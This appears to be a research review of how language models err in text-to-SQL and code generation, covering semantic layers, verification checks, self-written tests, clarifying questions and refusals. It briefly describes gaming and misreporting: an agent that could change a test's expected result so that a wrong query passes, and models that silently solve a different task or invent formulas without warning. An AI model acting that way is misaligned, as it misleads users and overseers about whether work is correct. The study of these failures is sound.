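Because each model answered the same questions both times, the researchers could use a paired test (the exact McNemar test), which considers only the questions where the outcome changed. For Opus, the outcome changed on 27 questions, 22 in one direction and 5 in the other. If the document made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time. The results for the other two models would be even less likely to occur by chance.

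Many of the errors that the document removed were substitutions. One table records each store's daily stock of each product. To find the current stock, a query should read only the latest day, but models given only the schema often added up all the days. A store that held 40 units every day for 1,000 days would appear to have 40,000. Rumiantsau and Fokeev report totals roughly 1,000 times too high.

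In other cases the model used the table for all sales channels, although "sales" at this company meant online sales unless the question said otherwise. It also wrote plausible but incorrect formulas for measures such as return rate and inventory turnover. One common error was easier to notice because the query returned nothing. The model counted back from today's date to find "last quarter", but the data ended in 2009.

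The researchers describe these types but don't count them, so it's unknown how many of the 79 corrected answers had been substitutions. They also didn't count silent errors separately. Some answers got worse when the document was added, but with one run per condition, the test can't show whether the cause was a misapplied rule or ordinary variation between runs.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev's employer, Cube, sells semantic layers, and parts of the study's design favoured the document. They chose to include questions that depended on the dataset's conventions, and the analyst who wrote the document knew the dataset, though not the final wording of the questions. A company writing definitions for questions it can't foresee should probably expect a smaller gain. Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, also judged all the answers, but this is less of a concern because it had the correct results, and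 a bias towards its own answers would probably have raised both of Sonnet's scores.

Even with the document, about 30% of the answers were wrong. Many of these questions needed a complicated query structure, or percentiles, correlations or other calculations that the document didn't define. A few were ambiguous. Rumiantsau and Fokeev expect a longer document to fix such failures, but they haven't tested this. They also mention an internal experiment in which an agent that had to look up equivalent definitions with tools, instead of having them in the prompt, did no better than the models with only the schema. They give no details, but if the result holds up, a company can't assume that an agent will find and use its definitions.

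### When the model has the rule and still gets it wrong

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built from the logs of a real business. It has 1,066 questions about subjects such as finance, treasury and human resources, and 96% of them require knowledge that isn't in the question or the schema. The best system was Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, a coding agent that can run and revise its queries. It answered 6.8% of the questions correctly with only the schema, 15.9% with a document about the business area, and 21.4% with just the rules relevant to the question.

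For a sample of 212 questions, the researchers also had experts write the queries:

| | Schema only | With the document | With the relevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Human experts | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |

The last column shows that the rules usually gave a person enough information to answer the question, so missing definitions can't explain most of the agent's failures. The agent struggled to turn the rules into SQL. The reference queries average 389 tokens, many times the length of the shop's query, and accuracy on the longest ones never rose above about 10%.

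These scores count every kind of failure, including queries that didn't run, so they are weak evidence about substitutions in particular. But next to them, the 68% on Cube's retail questions looks like a favourable case. The documents in *EntSQL* are only about two or three times as long as Cube's, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, tested 96 queries that two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, wrote from explicit definitions of sales and payment measures. The researchers' definitions specified, for example, when a refund counts and which exchange rate applies. They ran the queries on hundreds of small test databases, and 62 queries returned a wrong figure on at least one database, although 28 of those 62 were correct on the data the model had been shown.

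The most common mistake would look like this in the shop, if it kept refunds in a separate table:

```sql
SELECT COALESCE(
         (SELECT SUM(gross_amount - discount) FROM orders)
         - (SELECT SUM(amount) FROM refunds), 0) AS net_revenue
```

This returns 800 on the shop's data and follows the definition. But if there are no refunds, the second sum is `NULL`, and so is the whole subtraction. `COALESCE` then turns it into 0, so the shop appears to have had no revenue. In the programmed form, someone would write and test this formula once, whereas with a document the model has to get it right in every new query.

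Much larger models might make this mistake less often. The test databases were also designed to reveal such faults, so the 62 queries would not all give wrong answers in everyday use.

### Checking the query against the definitions

Pillai combines the two forms in *GROUND*. The model receives all the definitions and writes the SQL itself, but before the query runs, a program checks it for requirements such as the approved formula, approved joins and required filters. If a check fails, the model gets a list of the faults and up to three chances to correct them. The model can also decline to answer or ask for clarification.

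Pillai compared *GROUND* with three simpler systems, all using Claude Opus 4.8. The first test used 100 questions about invented car dealers, 82 of which required a query. The second used 40 questions about real vehicle complaints and recalls collected by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. The table shows how often each system returned the right values.

| System | What the model received | Car dealers | NHTSA |
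|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The schema | 0% | 65% |
| Schema retrieval | Parts of the schema that matched the question | 0% | 62% |
| Definitions only | Approved measures and ways to group them | 50.0% | 68% |
| *GROUND* | All definitions and access rules, with checks | 95.1% | 100% |

The zeros are less surprising given how this company defines "service revenue", which covers only closed orders from retail customers at active dealers. The schema doesn't specify these restrictions, so the direct system used a broader measure of revenue instead.

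The increase from 50.0% to 95.1% is harder to interpret. Some users are allowed to see only part of the data, such as a manager for the West who can see only dealers in that region. A query that covers the whole country leaks data to that manager and also gives a total for the wrong group. The definitions-only system broke these access rules on 35% of the questions, while *GROUND* never did. Pillai concludes that definitions aren't enough and that a program must enforce the rules.

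But the definitions-only system was not given the access rules, while *GROUND* had them in its prompt. *GROUND* answered 37 more questions correctly, but the checks led to a revision on only nine of the 82 questions. The checks can therefore account for at most nine of the 37, and most of the improvement probably came from the extra information. A fair test of enforcement would give both systems the same prompt and turn off the checks for one.

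*GROUND* also had no violations in any error category on either of these tests. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures because the system corrects its queries with the same checks Pillai uses to score them, as Pillai acknowledges. The reference queries for the car-dealer questions also came from the same definitions. Pillai wrote the NHTSA reference queries by hand, so that result is more independent, and three later runs on the same questions still averaged 97.1%.

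Four of *GROUND*'s answers to the car-dealer questions didn't match the reference. One had the right numbers in a different layout. The other three were for questions that didn't specify a year, and the definitions had no rule for that case. The model used the current year to date, while the reference query used 2025.

A harder set of 40 NHTSA questions included measures that weren't in the definitions. One was the "year-over-year change". Opus 4.8 should have declined to answer, but it made up a growth formula in all three runs. The checks also guaranteed little for a weak model. On the same set, Llama 3.3 70B never broke a filter or access rule, but it returned the right values only 25% of the time, partly because more than a third of its queries failed to run.

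*GROUND* used about five times as many tokens per car-dealer question as the direct system, mostly because of the long prompt, and took about 30% longer.

### Letting a program write the query

Ganz and Perigaud (2026) tested the programmed form in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*. They work at dbt Labs, which makes the semantic layer they tested. They asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex 11 questions about an insurance company, 20 times each. Both models scored 64.5% when they wrote SQL directly from the schema and 72.7% when they used the semantic layer.

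The averages differ only slightly, but the two approaches behaved very differently. With the semantic layer, both models were always right on eight questions and always failed the other three, which needed more joins than the program could build. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) shows that changing the model didn't help. When the models wrote their own SQL, Codex answered those three correctly every time and Sonnet did so 70% of the time, but on the other eight questions Codex scored only 51.2% and Sonnet 62.5%.

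Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model design three extra tables that joined some of the data in advance. The semantic layer could then handle every question, and its scores rose to 98.2% for Sonnet and 100% for Codex. The direct approach also improved, to 90.0% and 84.1%, so organizing the data better was enough to remove most of Sonnet's errors. However, the language model had designed the tables to make these 11 questions answerable, so the scores don't show how well a semantic layer would handle new ones.

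Ganz and Perigaud emphasize that the semantic layer returns an error message when it fails, while direct SQL returns a plausible wrong number. This is true when the program can't build a measure or join. But the program can't detect that the model has chosen the wrong measure, and Ganz and Perigaud don't explain what went wrong in Sonnet's remaining 1.8%. In a preliminary test, Opus 4.6 also missed about one in eight of the questions that the semantic layer could handle.

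The benchmark is probably too small to settle much more. Muller-Molina (2026), in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, reports that Bodo's competing product answered correctly in all 220 runs without hand-written definitions. No one has directly compared definitions written as a document with definitions written as a program, either. Ganz and Perigaud gave the models that wrote SQL the schema but no written definitions, and Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested only the document. Testing both forms on the same questions, with the same definitions, would show how much the program adds.

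### Keeping the definitions right

Someone has to write the definitions and update them when the business or the database changes. Painter and colleagues point out that changes to the schema could make their document less useful. Changing a definition also affects saved queries. Zhu and colleagues checked 48 queries that the models had written for an old definition against its replacement, and 42 were wrong. Most of these had already been wrong under the old definition. Of the 11 that had been right on every test database, eight failed under the new definition.

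With the programmed form, a company can change the formula in one place, and every new request will use it. Saved SQL and old spreadsheets will keep the old formula, which is sometimes correct, because a manager comparing this year's report with last year's may need last year's definition. The definitions need dates or version numbers, and each request must specify which version applies.

A mistake in a definition affects every answer that relies on it. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), which corrects errors in BIRD, cites a question about "at least 200 movies" whose evidence sentence gave the condition as "> 200". A model that followed the sentence would leave out anyone with exactly 200. If the shop's file omitted refunds from the formula, every report would show net revenue of 930. People often discover an error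 because two reports disagree, but these would all agree. Once someone noticed the mistake, though, correcting one line would fix every later report.

Definitions can also settle open requests. The third line of the shop's document, for example, defines "revenue" as net revenue. This makes the answers consistent, but a manager who meant gross revenue would still get the wrong figure, so the answer should state which definition it used.

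No company can define every measure in advance. If the manager asks for revenue after shipping costs and the definitions don't include it, a program that accepts only defined measures will return an error. If the model is instead given the definitions in a document, it may make up a formula, as Opus did for the year-over-year change.

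## Do restated requirements, reasoning and tests keep a program on the question asked?

A written definition helps only if the model applies it, which Claude Code often failed to do in the *EntSQL* benchmark. Several methods try to make the model use the information it already has by asking it to restate the request, reason in steps, or work out what the code should return on a small example. Unlike Selective Prompt Anchoring, these methods don't need access to the model's internal scores. Their main weakness is that a model that has misread the request can repeat the misreading in its restatement and tests.

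### Restating the request first

Liu and colleagues tried three prompting methods on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the smallest model in their study. In Self-Refine, the model explains the task in its own words before writing code. In chain-of-thought prompting, it reasons step by step. The third method adds similar code from the same project to the prompt. They tested the first two on HumanEval and the third on the Python tasks from CoderEval, then inspected a random sample of the programs by hand.

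| Tasks | Method | Programs that passed the tests | Requirement conflicts in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Original prompt | 61.6% | 28 in 115 programs |
| HumanEval | Restating the task | 54.3% | 9 in 115 |
| HumanEval | Step-by-step reasoning | 51.8% | 15 in 115 |
| CoderEval | Original prompt | 14.8% | 38 in 144 programs |
| CoderEval | Adding project code | 26.5% | 17 in 144 |

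Restating the task removed about two-thirds of the conflicts, but fewer programs worked. The model failed 17 tasks it had solved before and, judging by the scores, solved only about five it had previously failed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, saying that a small model makes mistakes in the extra steps and then builds on them. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test on a larger model.

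The two measures can move in opposite directions because Liu and colleagues don't count incomplete programs or errors of reasoning as hallucinations. In some programs, a subtler mistake may have replaced an obvious conflict. One task was to add up the absolute values of some numbers and multiply the total by the product of their signs, where each sign is 1, −1 or 0. The original program used the absolute value of the product of the numbers instead. After restating the task, the model wrote a program that used the signs but allowed only 1 and −1, so it is right unless the list contains a zero. In the shop example, the equivalent would be a query that returns 930 instead of 1,000.

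Adding project code improved both measures. This method gives the model information it lacked, much as a semantic layer does, so the result provides little evidence about whether restating requirements or reasoning helps.

### Checking the restatement against an example

A restatement is more useful if there is a way to find out that it is wrong. Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Fixing Large Language Models' Specification Misunderstanding for Better Code Generation*, use the examples that often come with a programming task, each of which gives an input and the expected output. They call their method μFiX. Suppose the manager's request included the shop's three orders and the answer 800. The method would then work like this:

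1. The model explains how to get from the three orders to 800.
2. The method hides the 800, and the model works out the answer again by following its own explanation. If the explanation says to add up the gross amounts, it gets 1,000.
3. Because 1,000 doesn't match, the method tells the model that its explanation is wrong and asks for a new one.
4. The model writes the query with the new explanation in the prompt.
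5. The method runs the query on the three orders. If the result is wrong, the model describes what the query actually does, compares this with the explanation, and rewrites the explanation before trying again.

By default, the model gets one new explanation in step 3 and one more attempt in step 5.

The second step hides the expected output so that the model can't copy it. One HumanEval task asks for the sum of a number's decimal digits, with the sum written in binary. For 1000, the sum is 1, but a program that converted 1000 to binary before adding the digits would get 6. GPT-3.5's first explanation gave the expected output but reached it by faulty logic, and the mistake showed only when the model had to derive the output itself.

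With μFiX, GPT-3.5's score rose from 73.8% to 90.2% on HumanEval and from 16.3% to 35.7% on APPS, a set of harder problems from programming competitions. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's score rose from 76.2% to 83.5% on HumanEval and from 4.0% to 14.0% on APPS. Tian, Chen and Zhang compared μFiX with 15 other prompting methods. With the strongest of these, which combines structured reasoning with repairs after a failed test, GPT-3.5 scored 81.7% on HumanEval and 25.0% on APPS.

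They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the check on the explanation (steps 2 and 3), GPT-3.5 scored 81.1% and 24.3%, about the same as the strongest competing method. Without step 5, it scored 85.4% and 27.7%. So most of the advantage over that competing method seems to depend on checking the explanation before writing the code. The full method used about 12 times as many tokens as a plain prompt and took four times as long.

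These are gains in overall correctness on two models that are now old, and nobody counted how many of the repaired programs had computed a related quantity. μFiX also did better with more examples, scoring 82.3% on HumanEval with one example per task, 85.4% with two and 90.2% with all of them. A wrong explanation can fit one example by luck, but it is less likely to fit several.

### Which examples tell two quantities apart

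An example can reveal a substitution only if the requested and substituted quantities have different values on it. The table shows what three queries return on different test data for the shop.

| Test data | Expected net revenue | Gross query | Query that omits refunds | Correct query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order of 100, no discount or refund | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Order 1: 300 with a discount of 30 | 270 | 300 | 270 | 270 |
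| Order 2: 250 with a refund of 130 | 120 | 250 | 250 | 120 |
| All three original orders | 800 | 1,000 | 930 | 800 |

All three queries pass on the plain order in the first row. On order 1, the gross query fails but the one that omits refunds passes. On order 2, both of those queries fail, although a query that subtracted refunds but omitted discounts would pass. To check the whole formula, a tester therefore needs both a discount and a refund in the data.

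Test data needs to include the feature that makes the two quantities differ, which is also the idea behind synthetic test databases. Plain examples are probably the first that come to mind, but they are the least useful here because they lack that feature. A larger table of plain orders would not help either.

Someone must also know the expected answer. The manager doesn't know the shop's total net revenue, but she can easily work out what the shop kept from a 250 sale after refunding 130.

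### When the model writes its own tests

Most requests come without examples, so researchers have had models write them. When GPT-3.5 wrote three tests per task, μFiX scored 86.0% on HumanEval, which was lower than its score with all the supplied examples but higher than that of the best competing method. Tian, Chen and Zhang examined some of the cases that got worse and found tests that were wrong or covered only one branch of the task.

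An earlier method copes with bad tests by generating a great many of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval task. Their method runs every program on every test and puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. Each group gets a score:

score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

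The method then picks a program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose the model writes ten queries for the shop, six for gross revenue and four for net. It also writes ten tests. Three use plain orders and accept both kinds of query, five expect net revenue, and two expect gross revenue. The four net queries each pass eight tests, for a score of 4 × 8 = 32, and the six gross queries each pass five, for a score of 6 × 5 = 30. The method therefore picks a net query, even though most of the queries are wrong. If three tests instead expect net revenue and four expect gross, the net group scores 4 × 6 = 24 and the gross group scores 6 × 7 = 42. The method then picks a gross query, because the misreading is common in both the queries and the tests.

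CodeT raised the share of tasks that code-davinci-002 solved from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval and from 58.1% to 67.7% on MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. Chen and colleagues say the scoring assumes, among other things, that wrong programs are diverse, so two of them will rarely agree by chance. That assumption is reasonable for random slips but much less so for substitutions. In the courier task from *Argo-Bench*, most runs returned the same wrong count, so a vote among them would have selected it.

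One of CodeT's failures is a substitution of this kind. The task was to sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if it is even. For `[2, 4, 3, 5]`, the first and last values add up to 7, so the order should be ascending. Four programs added up all the values instead, which gives 14 and the opposite order. CodeT ranked these above the three programs that added only the first and last values. The task's wording, "sum( first index value, last index value)", contributed to the error. With a weaker model, code-cushman-001, CodeT ranked another group first on 53 of 164 tasks even though the model had written a correct program. Chen and colleagues attribute about 80% of these cases to the model's failure to understand the task.

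In another task, the program had to check that every number in a list was below a threshold. Thirty programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold, and they passed 226 of the model's tests, while the correct programs passed 218. At least eight tests must therefore have contained the same error. CodeT still chose correctly because the correct programs outnumbered the wrong ones 61 to 30, but a method that only counted passed tests would have picked the wrong ones.

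Later work has kept finding bad tests. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports incorrect expectations in tests from all three systems it examined, including GPT-4o. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) filters out invalid tests by checking agreement between programs and tests, as CodeT does. This should remove isolated mistakes, but it would not remove a misreading shared by most of the programs.

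A bad test does more damage when the model uses it to repair code. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that models did better when they were told only whether a program had failed than when the feedback included incorrect details. If a faulty test expects 1,000, a model given that number may well change a correct query to return the gross figure.

### How often code and tests share a mistake

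Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had each of five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write tests for its own faulty programs, which ran without crashing but gave at least one wrong output. A test counted as catching the fault if the faulty program failed it and the benchmark's reference solution passed it.

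Tests caught about 25% of the faults when a model wrote them in a fresh conversation from the task description alone, and about 14% when it wrote them after the faulty code in the same conversation. All five models showed this pattern.

Another comparison suggests why. In fresh conversations, the researchers showed the model the faulty code with or without the task description. Adding the description improved detection by only about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Once it saw the code, the model seems to have tested what the code did and largely ignored what the task asked for.

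Extra reasoning did not solve this. The researchers asked the models to summarize the code first, reason step by step, or question their own tests afterwards. In each case, fault detection stayed 13 to 16 points below that of tests written from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it questioned its own tests, but caught fewer faults.

Tests written with the code in view often ran the program on inputs where it went wrong but failed to catch the fault, so the choice of inputs does not seem to be the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the tests' expected answers were wrong, though they didn't check them directly. In the shop example, such a test would use order 2, refund included, and expect 250.

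These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary test repeats a misreading. The researchers excluded faults that most of the benchmark's tests exposed, and for each task they kept the program that failed the fewest tests. A test can miss one of these harder-to-detect faults without being based on the mistake that caused it. The study also included faults of all kinds and gives no separate figure for substitutions. The drop from 25% to 14% is more informative than either number because it shows the effect of letting the model see its own code.

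It therefore helps to write the tests first, or in a separate conversation that contains only the request and the definitions. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes its tests before the code and may then revise both. This lets it repair a bad test, but it could also change an expected result from 800 to 1,000 so that the gross query passes. Keeping the original tests, or at least showing the user any change to them, would guard against this.

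A fresh conversation with the same model is only partly independent, since the model has the same tendencies in both. If the shop's treatment of refunds isn't documented, the tests will probably be based on the same usual practice as the code. A different model might help more, but Konstantinou and colleagues didn't try one. Chen and colleagues gave weaker models tests written by code-davinci-002. On MBPP, this raised InCoder's score from 34.4% to 50.3%, while code-cushman-001 gained only 4.3 points. The new tests came from a stronger model as well as a different one, so the gains can't be credited to independence alone.

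### Letting the user approve the tests

Only the user knows what the request meant. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which has the model write tests and asks the user whether each one is right. TiCoder then discards every program that fails a test the user accepted or passes one the user rejected.

To keep the number of questions small, the system starts with the test that divides the programs most evenly. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the formula:

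score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

The two groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it. With six gross queries and four net ones, a test on a plain order scores 0 because all ten pass. A test that expects 120 for order 2 scores 4/6, or about 0.67. The system would therefore ask the manager, "For a sale of 250 with a refund of 130, should net revenue be 120?" If the manager says yes, the system removes all six gross queries.

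Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three tasks each, and each task was to find the one correct program among five. Participants succeeded 40% of the time without tests, and 84% of the time when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. They also reported less mental effort with the tests, and the time they took did not differ significantly. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 were from universities. The researchers picked tests that each ruled out one or two of the wrong programs, so the study shows how much good tests can help, but doesn't measure how often a model supplies them.

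In a third version, participants had to fill in the expected output themselves, and success fell to 64%, which was not significantly better than with no tests. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For `[1, 2, 4, 6]` the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 already filled in accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. They had substituted the first gap inside the list for the smallest missing number. It is unclear how many would have approved a test that wrongly expected 3, which would have made the system discard every correct program.

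For a larger test, the researchers replaced the user with each benchmark's reference solution, which always answers correctly. GPT-4-32k's score on MBPP rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one question and 83.7% after five. On HumanEval it rose from 60.7% to 76.1% and then 79.5%. Real users make mistakes, so Fakhoury and colleagues call these results an upper bound. They also report an average gain of about 46 points within five questions when the user supplies outputs, but the scores in their results table give an average gain of about 33.

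TiCoder also gained from running the tests instead of only showing them to the model. It solved 76.1% of HumanEval tasks after one question, while GPT-4-32k solved 65.3% with one of HumanEval's own tests in its prompt. The comparison is uneven because TiCoder could choose from 100 programs, while the 65.3% is for a single attempt. But TiCoder discards programs that fail the test, and a model that only has the test in its prompt can still write code that fails it.

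Asking the user to approve or reject tests can also clarify an underspecified request. *Intent Formalization* gives the example of a request for the elements that two lists share, which doesn't say whether to keep duplicates. The user rejects a test whose expected output includes duplicates, and the system drops the programs that keep them. A manager who asked only for "revenue" could settle the question about order 2 by accepting or rejecting a test, without knowing the terms "gross" and "net".

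TiCoder's ranking of tests depends on disagreement among the programs. If all ten queries compute gross revenue, every test scores 0, including the one on order 2 that would expose the mistake, so the ranking doesn't put the manager's question about refunds ahead of any other. A developer could avoid this by always including a test for each part of a written definition, such as one order with a discount and one with a refund, even when the queries agree on them.

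## When does a model ask or decline instead of guessing?

Definitions and tests help when a request has one right answer that the model could find. If the manager asks only for "revenue", or wants net revenue from a table that doesn't record discounts or refunds, nobody can know that a query is right. The model could ask a question, decline, or answer and state what it assumed. In evaluations so far, models have more often just written the code.

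### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) partly blame models' guessing on how benchmarks award points. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess can earn a point but never lose one, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software.

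The incentive changes if a wrong answer costs points. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and the model's chance of being right is p. On average, answering earns:

p − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If c is 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If "revenue" is equally likely to mean gross or net, a guess has a 50% chance and loses one point on average (0.5 − 1.5). Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, so that the model knows how cautious to be. (They print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

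A clarifying question can be better than "I don't know" because the manager may still get the right number. If answering the question is as much trouble to her as losing 0.4 points, and her reply always leads to the right answer, asking scores 0.6. With c at 3, guessing scores higher only if the model is more than 90% sure.

This argument shows that the scoring rewards guessing, but not that the scoring is why a particular model guesses. It also applies better to missing data than to requests with more than one reading. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They exclude such cases from their definition of an error because the mistake can't be detected from the prompt and response alone. The threshold also depends on the model accurately estimating how likely its answer is to be correct. A model that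 has matched "revenue" to a column of the same name may assign high confidence to the wrong total.

### How often models ask

In an early test, Wu and Fard (2024, *HumanEvalComm*) rewrote the 164 HumanEval tasks by hand to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, and told the models to either write code or ask questions. More than 60% of the responses were code, and for most models the share of correct programs fell by 35% to 52%.

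Some of those responses were reasonable. One original task adds 1 to every number in a list. The ambiguous version says "incremented by a number" but keeps an example in which 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4, so a model can work out the number without asking.

Newer models still miss most of the necessary questions. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 419 underspecified programming tasks, each with a list of necessary questions, and 80 fully specified ones. When the models could choose between asking and writing code, they asked 19% of the listed questions on average. GPT-5.5 asked only 15%, although 59% of the questions it asked were on the list. Sensible questions that weren't on the list counted as unnecessary. All four models ran with low reasoning effort and might do better at a higher setting.

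These prompts at least told the models that they could ask. Another benchmark, *ClarEval* (2026), instructs models to ask about anything ambiguous. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant asks without such a prompt. It probably asks even less.

Telling a model to ask questions doesn't guarantee a good result either. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks from paid jobs on the freelance site Upwork. Each model questioned a simulated client before building the software. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on a quiz about what the client wanted, but its software passed all the tests on only 67% of the tasks. One missed detail is enough to fail a task, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The simulated client had the complete requirements, and another model checked its replies, which is more help than most real clients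 could give.

### Finding a question worth asking

A system that asks about everything would soon annoy its users, so researchers have looked for ways to ask only the questions that matter. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) has a model write several programs for the same request and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the model compares the programs and asks about the difference. Given a request to "sort a list", some programs might sort in ascending order and others in descending order. When ten people answered the questions, GPT-4's score on a set of simple Python exercises rose from 71.0% to 80.8%.

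This signal can prompt unnecessary questions and miss necessary ones. Programs may disagree because one of them has a bug, and in Fang and colleagues' test only 17% of ClarifyGPT's questions were on the list. Like TiCoder, ClarifyGPT also finds nothing to ask about if every program makes the same mistake.

CONTRA, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, starts with the questions instead. For the shop, one possible question is whether to subtract refunds. CONTRA would write three programs that subtract them and three that don't, then run all six on the same inputs. On order 2, the first group returns 120 and the second returns 250, so CONTRA would keep the question. CONTRA asked 38% of the listed questions on average, and 45% of the questions it asked were on the list. Both figures are better than ClarifyGPT's, but CONTRA still missed most of the questions it should have asked.

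### AskWise: asking when the result would change

*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) applies a similar idea to databases. The system runs candidate queries and asks about a choice only after finding two results that differ because of that choice alone.

Suppose the manager asks which region had the higher revenue. The system could subtract discounts or not, and refunds or not, which gives four possible queries:

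| | Without subtracting refunds | Subtracting refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Without subtracting discounts | North, 550 to 450 | South, 450 to 420 |
| Subtracting discounts | North, 520 to 410 | South, 410 to 390 |

The system could proceed like this:

1. It runs the query that subtracts nothing and gets North.
2. It runs the query that subtracts only refunds and gets South. The two queries differ only in their treatment of refunds, so it asks the manager about refunds.
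3. She says to subtract them. Two queries are still possible, and one of them has already returned South.
4. It runs the other, which also returns South, and gives that answer without asking about discounts.

If the manager had asked for total revenue instead, the four queries would return 1,000, 930, 870 and 800, and the system would have to ask both questions.

When more than one question matters, AskWise can rank them with a method called EC2. The method links every pair of candidates that give different answers and favours the question whose reply should break the most links. In the table, each of the two North results is linked to both South results, which makes four links. A reply about refunds leaves only North results or only South results, so it breaks all four links. A reply about discounts leaves one of each, so it breaks three.

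Doubts about the data work the same way. In an example from the paper, a user asks for total revenue. The completed orders come to \$100, and one pending order has no amount recorded. SQL skips the missing amount, so the total is \$100 whether or not pending orders count. If the missing amount is \$50, the total is \$150 with pending orders and \$100 without them. A system that looked only at the current results would not ask which total the user wants. AskWise also tries possible values for the missing amount, so it can find the difference.

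#### How well it worked

Liang and colleagues first compared ways of choosing questions on 300 tasks with generated sales data. Each task left four choices open, one about the meaning of the request and three about possible duplicate records. Answering immediately gave the right answer 38% of the time. Asking all four questions always gave the right answer, as did choosing questions with EC2, which asked 1.81 on average. The system already knew the result of every candidate query in this comparison.

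In a second test, on 120 yes-or-no tasks, the system had to decide which queries to run. It never gave a wrong answer. It averaged 0.81 questions per task if it waited until it had proved which question was best, and 0.84 if it asked as soon as it found one that mattered. Waiting took about 0.6 more queries per task, so it is worthwhile if asking a question is more trouble than running about 25 queries. That seems likely for a busy manager, unless each query takes minutes to run.

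The accuracy was perfect because the simulated users always told the truth and the reading they had in mind was always among the candidates. Real systems have to come up with the candidates themselves. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao Lite to suggest up to four queries for each of 155 ambiguous questions from the AmbiQT benchmark, which pairs each question with two accepted queries. Each model missed about 30% of the accepted queries. A system can't settle on a reading it never considered unless the manager volunteers it.

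To find out why some suggested queries matched neither accepted query, they also sampled 100 of them, 50 from each model, all of which ran without an error. The output columns differed in 46, the tables or joins in 28, the aggregation in 27, the filters in 19, and the ranking or treatment of ties in 14. Some queries had more than one difference. Any of these differences could involve a substitution, but they didn't count substitutions separately.

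Not all 100 queries were wrong. One returned the columns in the order the user had requested, while the accepted query reversed them. Another counted friends for all 16 students, while both accepted queries left out the two students who had none. OpenAI's Codex labelled the differences in a single pass, so the counts are rough.

### Requests that cannot be met

When the data can't supply an answer, the model should decline. The largest recent test of this, *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), uses programming requests rather than business measures. It tested 17 open-weight models on 270 requests, most of which nobody could fulfil as written. Some named a software package that doesn't exist. Others were mathematically impossible, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly the distinct items in a stream, however many there are.

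The models wrote code based on something false in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. In the other 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. Two-thirds of the false answers came with no warning. In another 13%, the model solved a different task or dropped a requirement without saying so, the behavior closest to a substitution. That share is approximate, because the model that judged the responses agreed with human labels of this kind only 67% of the time.

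The models were much better at catching requests that looked odd than ones that looked plausible. They gave false answers to 14% of the requests with a misspelled package name, but to 94% of those with a plausible, correctly spelled JavaScript package that didn't exist. Larger models gave fewer false answers, especially when the request was theoretically impossible, where the rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. For invented packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%.

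A missing business measure should in one way be easier for a model to recognize than a non-existent package. The model can't memorize every published package, but the shop's schema is in the prompt, so it can check for a refund column. It still has to consider whether it could calculate the measure from other columns. The mistake is harder for the user to catch, because a program that needs a non-existent package usually fails when someone tries to install the package, whereas `SUM(gross_amount)` runs and returns 1,000.

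In 18% of the false answers about invented packages and features, the model used only real packages and made its false claim in a name, a comment or the explanation. These answers were closer to the shop's case. In some of them, the model wrote ordinary working code and gave it the invented name, much like heading a gross total `net_revenue`.

The 54% therefore does not estimate how often a model would invent net revenue. The test also left out closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra. In Pillai's test, however, Opus 4.8 made up a growth formula when it should have declined.

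### What questions and refusals cost

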